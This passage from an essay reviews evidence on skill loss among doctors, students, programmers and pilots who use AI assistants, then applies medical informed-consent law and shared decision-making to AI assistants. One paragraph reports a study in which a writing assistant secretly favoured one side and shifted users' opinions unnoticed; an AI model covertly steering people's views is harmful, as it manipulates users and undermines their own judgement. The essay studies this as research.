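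Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowering only in some cases, and they don't list the skills that qualify. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) go into more detail in *Autonomy by Design*, dividing autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine or programming, into competence and values that are authentically one's own. A coder who can no longer write code alone has lost some competence, but they think this may not matter if she now produces better code with an assistant than she once did by herself. They worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions or control over their values.

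They would also protect the ability to tell when a tool is failing. A worker can feel that a shovel is broken. Radiologists learn to pause an MRI scan when a patient doesn't hold their breath, because the image will be inaccurate, and pilots memorize how to respond to warning lights. AI systems give few such signals, so users often rely on a general impression of how reliable the system is. Buijsman and colleagues describe this as a problem of *metacognition*, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A user who is wrongly certain has no reason to stop and check.

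Noticing an assistant's mistakes also seems to qualify under Sharma and colleagues' definition. If a person takes many of her beliefs from an assistant that is sometimes wrong, the accuracy of those beliefs depends partly on whether she notices when it is wrong.

It is less clear that the coder can safely lose her skill. Buijsman and colleagues later argue that coding will still matter when computers generate most code, because it teaches people how programs work. People need that understanding to judge whether a program does what it should and, if it doesn't, to find out why. Mental arithmetic is similar, since it is useful today mainly because it gives people a feel for numbers. So the coder may be able to give up writing code but not the understanding she gained by writing it. Whether she can keep that understanding without practice is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement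 about deskilling depends on it.

Together, the two accounts suggest that a user should keep four abilities:

1. noticing when the assistant fails, at least when a lot is at stake;
2. judging what matters to her;
3. finding another source;
4. relearning the skill if she needs it again.

Suppose the programmer's assistant writes a billing program that runs smoothly but applies every discount twice. To notice, she must know roughly what the invoices should total and think to check them. If the assistant suggests storing customers' locations in case they prove useful, she has to decide whether she is willing to do that. When she is unsure, she needs a colleague or another source that doesn't share the assistant's errors. If she ever has to write code by hand again, she will probably relearn the skill faster than she first learned it, but a younger colleague who has always used an assistant would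 have no old skill to recover.

These abilities can partly make up for one another. A patient can't spot a wrong reading of his liver enzymes, but he doesn't need to if he can easily see a doctor. If he lived hundreds of miles from the nearest clinic, being able to tell that something was wrong would matter much more.

### Three effects that look alike

People who worry that AI erodes skills may mean any of three things. A person may lose a skill she had, never learn one, or do worse for a while after the help stops because she has got used to waiting for it. Someone who has lost a skill needs practice, a learner may need to work without the assistant from the start, and someone who has only got used to the help may need just a few days to adjust.

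| Effect | Example | What an experiment needs to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A programmer who used to write code alone no longer can | A test before she starts using the assistant, and another after long use and some time to readjust |
| Never acquiring a skill | A pupil who always asked for the answers can't solve an equation | A comparison with similar pupils who practised without the assistant |
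| Doing worse just after help stops | A writer used to suggestions gets stuck on her first day without them | A later test, to see whether she recovers |

Few studies meet these requirements. Buijsman and colleagues cite research which found that, among auditors with similar experience, those who had worked mainly with audit software were worse at audit tasks. They may have lost the ability or never developed it. In another study they cite, students who reviewed one another's work wrote concrete, relevant comments while an AI tool prompted them, and shorter, more generic ones after the prompts stopped. The students may have learned little, or they may have missed having the prompts.

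People can also learn to repeat a tool's mistakes. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, also cited by Buijsman and colleagues, participants sorted medical images with help from a biased AI system. They kept making more errors than other participants when they later worked without it.

### Colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that people lose skills they already had comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Software can now mark likely polyps on the screen as the camera moves. Colonoscopy is unusually suitable for studying skill loss because hospitals already record a standard measure of quality, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates go with fewer later cancers.

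Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of six percentage points with a statistical uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

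The later group of patients was somewhat younger than the earlier one, which would lower the rate, but included more men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the drop remained. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, thinks other differences between the groups probably still affected the result.

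The doctors also became busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Nobody recorded how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the examination. Doctors who examined patients more quickly could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

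The results with the software on also suggest that something besides skill changed. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than on days without it but lower than the 28.4% before it arrived. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. But doctors who had started to look less carefully might also have done worse with the software on, so these results don't rule out an effect on the doctors.

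Much of the drop came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest rates also fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues add that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

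Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more optimistic explanation, "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as making sure that the camera sees the whole bowel lining. This is possible, but the Polish data don't show that the doctors improved at anything else. Van de Sande and colleagues still recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular work with the software off. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating"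 and called for rigorous trials.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only this one study with direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since added more evidence. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six of them had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had performed 100 to 1,000.

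| Doctors | Before the software | With it on | Without it, on alternate dates | After it was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

The Polish rates count patients with at least one adenoma, and the Norwegian rates count patients with at least one polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 millimetres or larger. The software helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. They seemed to keep some of the gain after losing it, but the apparent lasting gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

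Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, which would make it a case of doing worse without expected help. The measures could also explain the difference. A doctor who began to miss tiny adenomas would do worse by the Polish measure but look unchanged by the Norwegian one. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, perhaps because they largely ignored it, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

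The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced group, the data are statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial had no randomly chosen comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and also found no decline in their unaided work. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the weaker ones stayed at the same level. The research team included developers of the software. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the software.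 It attributes this to the software drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If that is right, skill tests with the software off would miss the harm, because it happens while the doctor is using the software.

### Students, programmers and puzzle-solvers

The evidence that people learn less with an assistant is stronger, because researchers can assign learners at random. In the best-known study, by Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Compared with students who practised without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the students didn't realise their performance had suffered. A second group used an assistant designed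 to give hints instead of answers, and did about as well on the exam as students who practised without AI.

These students missed some of the practice through which they would have learned mathematics, rather than losing a skill they already had. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that people develop abilities by attempting something, failing and revising, so a learner whose tool does all this neither uses the ability nor develops it. The result with hints suggests that the students could get help and still learn, provided they made the attempts themselves.

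Shen and Tamkin's experiment is closer to the programmer's situation. They asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks using a Python library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. According to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), the assistance weakened developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Debugging, or finding out why a program goes wrong, is much of what a programmer needs to notice that an assistant has failed.

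Shen and Tamkin tested people on something new to them, so their result isn't evidence that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. But programming keeps changing, so someone who learned it ten years ago and has used an assistant for every new tool since may be unable to check much of her current work, even if she has forgotten nothing.

Wu and colleagues summarise experiments by Liu and colleagues on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, in which people did better with AI assistance but afterwards did worse and persisted less on their own. A person who gives up sooner will score lower even if she has forgotten nothing, and she is also likely to find it harder to relearn a skill.

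Wu and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard it can be to tell these effects apart. They analysed results from 124 people who solved logic puzzles in three phases, with help available only in the second. Each puzzle asked participants to put six objects in order using five clues. Some could press a button for AI help, which was simulated and always gave the correct position of one object. Each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 from the one point they earned for solving a puzzle.

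Every group improved with practice. From the first phase to the last, the number of objects that people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The people with cheap help had therefore learned more slowly, but they had not lost a skill. In the last phase they were as accurate as the others but slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had help.

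The differences in improvement were weak and not statistically significant. The experiment took about an hour, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. Performance with AI was also a misleading measure of ability. When Wu and colleagues used people's results from the middle phase to predict how they would do alone, the predictions were too high for those who had used the help and too low for those who hadn't. Employers and junior programmers could make the same mistake if they judge the programmer's ability by work done with an assistant.

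### How people use the assistant

In several of these studies, how people used the assistant mattered more than whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, and in three of them developers stayed mentally engaged and learned about as much as they would have alone. Some asked for explanations along with the code, while others asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, and that the number of requests made no difference once the researchers controlled for that time. Maier and colleagues cite similar research in which access to a language model had no average effect on learning, but people who asked for solutions understood less and those who asked for explanations understood more.

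These comparisons share a weakness, because people who ask for explanations may simply be more interested in learning. Experiments that change how people use the assistant avoid this problem, as the Turkish study did with safeguards that withheld answers. Maier and colleagues report that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and that people can get the answer from another chatbot instead.

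Maier and colleagues therefore tried to change how much help people asked for without restricting the help available. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave general guidance by default and a complete solution only on request. Some participants regularly saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills, with prompts to reflect on their own understanding. Others earned ten points for a correct answer with little or no help, five if they had used an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the complete answer.

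The points made no detectable difference, but the feedback cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half. A person who would otherwise have asked on half the exercises would ask on about a third. The feedback also improved test results, by about as much as moving someone from 50% to 60% correct. This is encouraging because the feedback left the choice to the user. But people are likely to think about their learning for a while after being told to, and one round of practice can't show whether they would still do so a month later.

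Buijsman and colleagues would change the division of labour instead. They object to arrangements in which a person mainly corrects a machine's work, because the machine's failures are rare and hard to see, and the person stops practising the task. For example, the more drivers trust a self-driving car, the more slowly they react when they have to take over. Drivers whose car only nudges the wheel and pedal show no such delay. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and the hospital followed up any patient whom either had flagged. The pair detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist kept reading scans.

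An ordinary user can sometimes do the same by working out her own answer before she looks at the assistant's. The programmer would find this harder, because she and the assistant work on the same code. For such cases, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular sessions without AI, like the training pilots must repeat. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such sessions also teach people to notice when AI fails.

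### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than anyone has worked with chatbots. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

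This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep only the ability to supervise, because supervising depends on the skills that declined most. It also bears on whether the programmer can keep her understanding without practice. Her typing and her memory of the language may survive years of disuse, while she loses track of how her own software fits together. In that case, writing code by hand for an hour a week would help less than it seems to, and she would do better to spend the hour predicting what the assistant's code will do before she runs it.

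Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and other research conflicts with the finding on hand flying. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń's team cite a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. Unlike most people who use assistants, pilots also became competent before they relied on automation, and airlines test them regularly.

### Weaker evidence, and evidence on the other side

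Several widely reported studies add little to these results. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found the least connectivity between brain regions in those using a language model, but the sample was small, and a published critique identifies problems in the analysis. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported thinking less critically when they had more confidence in the AI, but the study relies on their own accounts of how hard they thought. Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially the youngest, but people who dislike that kind of thinking may use AI more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) found that members of a German university became less confident over six months that they could prove an AI's answers to difficult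 problems correct. Only 21 to 36 people took part in each round, and there was no comparison group.

However, Margondai and colleagues treat Benge and Scullin's large 2025 meta-analysis of older adults, mentioned earlier, as the strongest evidence against a general decline. Benge and Scullin contrast the "digital dementia" hypothesis, that a lifetime of relying on devices weakens the mind, with the "technological reserve" hypothesis, that using them helps to protect it. Their results favour technological reserve, though the link may not be causal.

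The analysis is far larger than any of the studies of AI, but it measured impairment in general, and a person can forget how to read a map or write a difficult letter without showing any sign of impairment. It also mostly covered older technology, such as computers and the internet, which people often have to learn to use. It is therefore strong evidence against the claim that relying on devices damages people's minds in general, but hardly any evidence against the claim that people lose the particular skills they stop using.

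### What nobody has measured

AI researchers have paid little attention to skill loss. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none about deskilling. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten concerned risks to users' thinking or mental health. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and this one left out medical and educational journals, where much of the relevant research appears. But many of the people who build assistants publish at the conferences it covered.

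The existing studies mostly cover short periods and tasks with right answers, such as identifying adenomas or writing a working program. None tested whether people get worse at making decisions about their own lives, such as whether to leave a job or how to answer a friend they have hurt. Yet this is the kind of skill that Sharma and colleagues, and Buijsman and colleagues, would least like people to lose.

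The closest evidence is about influence rather than skill. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned toward that side. According to Buijsman and colleagues, only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. The study shows that an assistant can shift people's judgments without their knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they become less able to judge.

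Measuring that ability would be difficult, since researchers have no list of correct answers to personal questions such as whom to marry. But they could study how people decide by asking them to work through a personal decision alone, before and after several months of using an assistant. They could record whether each person can say what matters to her and why, foresees how others will react, and decides without needing somebody to confirm the choice. A month later, they could ask whether she still stands by it.

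The researchers would have to assign an assistant to each participant, because people who find decisions hard are more likely to ask for a verdict. This is practical at least for short periods, since the three-week study that Cheng and colleagues reanalysed gave 1,015 people assistants with different manners. A similar year-long trial might show whether people who send a partner messages written by an assistant become worse at finding their own words, or whether they asked for scripts because they had always found it hard.

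## Informed consent and shared decision-making in medicine

A patient about to have his gallbladder removed can't read his own scan, judge the surgeon's technique or check how often the operation goes wrong. Hardly anyone thinks this disempowers him, provided he properly consented to the operation. Doctors, judges and philosophers have spent more than fifty years working out what proper consent requires. Roughly, they have concluded that a patient may defer to the doctor about what is wrong and what each treatment would probably do, as long as the patient decides whether to have the treatment.

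### What consent requires

The standard philosophical account is Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). Bioethicists usually divide consent into five elements:

1. *Capacity*: the patient is able to make this decision. Clinicians often look for four abilities, which are stating a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them.
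2. *Disclosure*: the doctor tells the patient what matters for the decision.
3. *Understanding*: the patient grasps what the doctor has said.
4. *Voluntariness*: nobody pressures or manipulates the patient.
5. *Authorisation*: the patient actually gives permission.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of "informed consent". In the first, a patient authorises a treatment intentionally, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. In the second, the consent satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. Someone who signs a form without reading it may have consented only in the second sense.

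Consent requires only a modest understanding. The gallbladder patient has to know that he might bleed or get an infection, and roughly how likely these complications are. He doesn't have to meet Hills's conditions for understanding why the operation works, and he can take every figure on the surgeon's word.

### What a patient would want to know

For much of the twentieth century, courts judged whether a doctor had told a patient enough by what other doctors usually told their patients. Two cases did much to change this.

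Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old typist at the FBI with pain between his shoulder blades. In 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he had lost the use of his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice because it might discourage patients from having surgery they needed.

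In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial after the trial judge had ended the case before the jury could consider it. The court rejected professional custom as the standard for what doctors must disclose. It doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure, and said that even if they did, letting it set the limit would give them control over a choice that belongs to the patient. A doctor must therefore mention a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's situation would probably think it important. The court traced this duty to the patient's dependence on the doctor for information, which it called "well-nigh abject".

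The duty to disclose doesn't cover every remote risk, or obvious ones such as infection. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without consent. They can also withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient, but not just because it might lead the patient to refuse treatment. A patient who sues must also show that the undisclosed risk occurred and that a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment. By 2016 nearly half of American states had adopted a standard based on the reasonable patient.

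The UK Supreme Court formally abandoned the professional standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall. When diabetic mothers give birth vaginally, the baby's shoulders get stuck in 9–10% of cases. Her obstetrician didn't tell her this because grave harm to the baby was very unlikely and the obstetrician believed that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. Montgomery's son got stuck, was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes and developed cerebral palsy.

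The lower courts had ruled against Montgomery. Medical experts had supported the obstetrician's decision not to warn her, and Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size without asking about specific risks. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour and required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and any risk that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to that particular patient. The judges cited an Australian case about a risk of blindness in one eye, which mattered more than usual because the patient was already blind in the other. They added that doctors must discuss the risks in a way the patient can follow, and that "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature doesn't fulfil this duty.

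Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were both general practitioners, yet she still didn't ask her obstetrician the question that mattered. If she couldn't, many users of AI assistants won't either. An assistant that answers only what these users ask leaves them without information they need, as the obstetrician left her.

### Four models of the doctor

The law sets a minimum for disclosure but doesn't settle how much a doctor should influence the decision. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) compares four answers by applying each to a 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and back at work, with a breast tumour that hadn't spread. Removing only the lump, followed by radiation, offered the same survival as removing the breast. The benefit of adding chemotherapy was uncertain.

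| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's task | What the doctor tells this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Choose what is best and encourage the patient to agree | A radiation specialist will be coming to see her, and a few hard months of chemotherapy are worth it |
| Informative | Fixed and known to the patient | Supply the facts and carry out her choice | The survival and recurrence rates, and a trial she could join, with no recommendation |
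| Interpretive | Unclear and conflicting | Help her work out what she wants | She seems to want to fight the cancer and still have time for her new life, which suggests radiation without chemotherapy. Is that right? |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argue for the health-related values the doctor thinks best | She should have radiation and join the trial, partly because it will help future patients |

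Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They object that under the informative model, doctors treat patients as if they already know what they want, whereas autonomy involves examining one's desires and sometimes revising them, an idea they take partly from Frankfurt. Critics reply that doctors have no special knowledge of how much health matters compared with other things, and that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on her doctor's values. Emanuel and Emanuel answer that the doctor only persuades, and that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who doesn't order every test.

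This answer is weaker for AI assistants. A few companies supply most of them, and users have little idea which values each favours. A doctor with unusual views on chemotherapy influences a few hundred patients, but a popular assistant with the same views could influence millions. A deliberative assistant therefore warrants more caution than a deliberative doctor.

Emanuel and Emanuel accept the other models in some circumstances. Paternalism suits emergencies. The interpretive model suits a woman with leukaemia who had decided against more chemotherapy but relapses a few months before the birth of her first grandchild. The informative model may suit a single visit to a walk-in clinic, where the doctor doesn't know the patient. Most questions to an assistant resemble the walk-in visit. An assistant that remembers its user could try to follow the interpretive model, but Emanuel and Emanuel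 warn that doctors who lack the time or skill for it may present their own values as the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may accept them.

### Three steps to a shared decision

Shared decision-making turns these ideals into something a doctor can do in a consultation. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, set out three steps:

1. *Choice talk*: the doctor makes sure the patient knows that there is more than one reasonable option.
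2. *Option talk*: the doctor describes the options in more detail, often with the help of a leaflet, diagram or website.
3. *Decision talk*: the doctor helps the patient consider what matters most to her and decide.

Shared decision-making aims to move the patient from her first reaction to an informed preference. The steps needn't happen in one sitting, since people often want to go home, read and talk to their families. *A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand et al., 2017) revised the first step so that the doctor offers support while introducing the options. Patients given only a list of options can feel abandoned.

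There is good evidence for *patient decision aids*, which support these steps. These are booklets, videos or websites that state the decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option and help people clarify their values. The latest review of them by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It compares people who used an aid with people who received usual care, across 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

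| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a choice that fits one's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | 9,377 |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | 25,492 |
| Having an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | 7,796 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10 points lower out of 100 | 58 | 12,104 |
| Being unsure of one's own values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 | 11,880 |
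| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | 4,348 |
| Regretting the decision | No clear difference | 22 | 3,707 |

The reviewers rate the evidence as moderately certain for the first outcome and highly certain for the rest. Consultations took only about a minute and a half longer when doctors used the aid during them, and did not take longer when patients had used it beforehand.

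"Usual care" in these trials could mean general information or nothing at all, so an aid's benefit depends on what patients would otherwise get. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* (2025) reports a trial in which women with and without an aid felt equally well informed. The paper cites two similar trials and suggests that aids may not reduce patients' uncertainty where care is already good. An AI assistant might be most helpful to people who have nobody else to explain their options.

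### A worked example

The Cochrane trials mostly tested materials that experts had prepared in advance, whereas an assistant would have to write its own during the conversation. Suppose the patient with the blood test is 61 and his results also show high cholesterol. He asks an assistant whether to start a statin, a daily tablet that lowers cholesterol and so helps prevent heart attacks and strokes. The figures below are rounded, and a real patient's would depend on his health.

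The assistant begins by telling him he has a choice. "There's more than one sensible answer for someone with your level of risk," it writes. "You could start the tablets, change your diet and test again in six months, or leave things as they are. It depends partly on how you feel about taking a tablet every day." It asks what he has already heard about statins, and he says that a friend gave them up because his legs hurt.

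The assistant then compares the options. Of 100 people with his risk, about ten will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years without a statin, and about seven will with one. So the tablets help about three of them, 90 would have been fine anyway, and seven have a heart attack or stroke despite taking them. Changing his diet will probably lower his cholesterol less than a statin would. The tablets cause muscle aches in about one person in 100, which usually stop when the person stops taking them. Over ten years, they also cause about one extra case of diabetes among the 100. When the assistant asks him to put this in his own words, he writes that the tablets would stop him having a heart attack. The assistant explains that they would make one less likely, and goes over the numbers again.

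Finally, it asks what matters most to him. He says running keeps him sane, and that his father had a stroke and never spoke properly again. The assistant points out that these concerns favor different choices. "If your legs hurt, would you be willing to stop for a few weeks to see if it was the tablets?" He says he would, and decides he would rather try them than wonder. The assistant tells him a doctor will want to check his liver enzymes first, and that he should avoid hard exercise for a week or so before that test. It suggests he tell the doctor about his running and his father, and adds that he can change his mind at any time.

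He has deferred to the assistant on every number and still made the decision himself. If it had told him that people with his risk should usually take a statin, the advice might have been good, but his running wouldn't have come up. Under the *Montgomery* test, a one-in-100 chance of muscle aches is something a runner's doctor should mention, even if an inactive patient might not care.

### How assistants have done so far

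About 22% of American adults occasionally use AI chatbots for health questions, according to figures cited in *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance* (2026). Few studies test whether chatbots help people make shared decisions. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on health communication, found five studies on shared decision-making, compared with 33 on answering patients' questions. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (2025) argues that assistants can explain a procedure in the patient's own language, answer questions at any hour and make disclosure less dependent on which surgeon the patient sees.

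A randomised trial, *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (2026), gave some patients a chatbot to help them decide about genetic testing for hereditary cancer. On scales from 0 to 100, they averaged 33 for conflict about the decision and 17.5 for regret, compared with 53 and 37 for patients who received enhanced usual care. The trial was too small to be more than exploratory. But knowledge of genetic testing stayed at about four out of ten or lower in both groups, so the chatbot may have made patients more comfortable with their decision without making them much better informed.

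*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) tested an assistant for patients with a childhood disease that inflames the joints. It seemed to help them prepare for appointments and think about their preferences. Rheumatologists judged most of its answers acceptably safe, but gave lower ratings for factual consistency and often disagreed with its choice of treatment. The researchers think it may be useful as a basis for discussion between doctors and patients, but not for recommending treatment by itself.

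In the largest test of how the public uses assistants for medical questions, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario directly, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, which was worse than the people without chatbots. The two groups were about equally accurate about what to do.

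Information got lost in both directions between users and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answers. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

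These models date from 2024, and current ones are more accurate and may ask better questions. The participants were acting out a script, and people with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. Still, the study shows that a model's accuracy on a complete case file is a poor guide to how well a patient will do with it. In the statin example, the assistant got the information it needed by asking for it.

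Doctors can also struggle to judge an assistant's answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used the two reliance ratios described earlier. Physicians who had been wrong switched to the assistant's correct answer 64% of the time, and those who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice 65% of the time. When they thought a cited source supported the assistant's answer, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time and resisted wrong advice 35% of the time. When they didn't, the figures were 34% and 92%. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have seen support in a source because they already believed the answer. Either way, a citation isn't a reliable sign that an answer is right, even for a trained reader. Citations probably don't make an assistant's option talk safe for lay patients, who are less able to judge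 a source.

The decision step depends on whether an assistant's advice responds to what the patient wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on a cancer case and a chest discomfort case, adding statements of the patient's values, such as caring more about quality of life than about living longer. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but on average the statements moved the ratings by only half a point to just over one point. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before it reasoned didn't help.

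It isn't clear how far the ratings should have moved, because some treatments are right for nearly everyone, whatever they value. Basu also used only two cases, ran each test once and relied on the models' ratings of themselves, and newer models have since appeared. The differences between models' starting points are more troubling, because a patient who didn't mention his preferences might have got bolder or more cautious advice depending on which company's assistant he used, and had no way of knowing.

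### Where the medical template breaks

A surgeon asks for consent to one operation on one day, whereas people consult an assistant over months about many things. *More than Decision Support* (2026) asked patients to report each day what they had asked an assistant, what a doctor had told them and how the two differed. There may be no single moment at which a patient could consent to this kind of reliance. Doctors face a similar problem with long-term treatment and deal with it through regular reviews, such as a yearly appointment to ask whether the tablets still suit the patient. The occasional check-ins that Sharma and colleagues suggest could do the same for assistants.

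Consent also works because doctors have duties that patients can enforce. The *Montgomery* judges said the law was needed to make even hurried doctors, and those with little talent for conversation, stop and talk to patients. No comparable duty requires a general assistant to raise risks the user hasn't asked about. The *Canterbury* judges based a doctor's duty on the patient's trust and dependence, and someone with no doctor may depend on an assistant just as heavily. A court might extend that reasoning to assistants, but it would have to decide who owes the duty, since a company whose software answers millions of strangers is in a very different position from a surgeon who has examined one patient.

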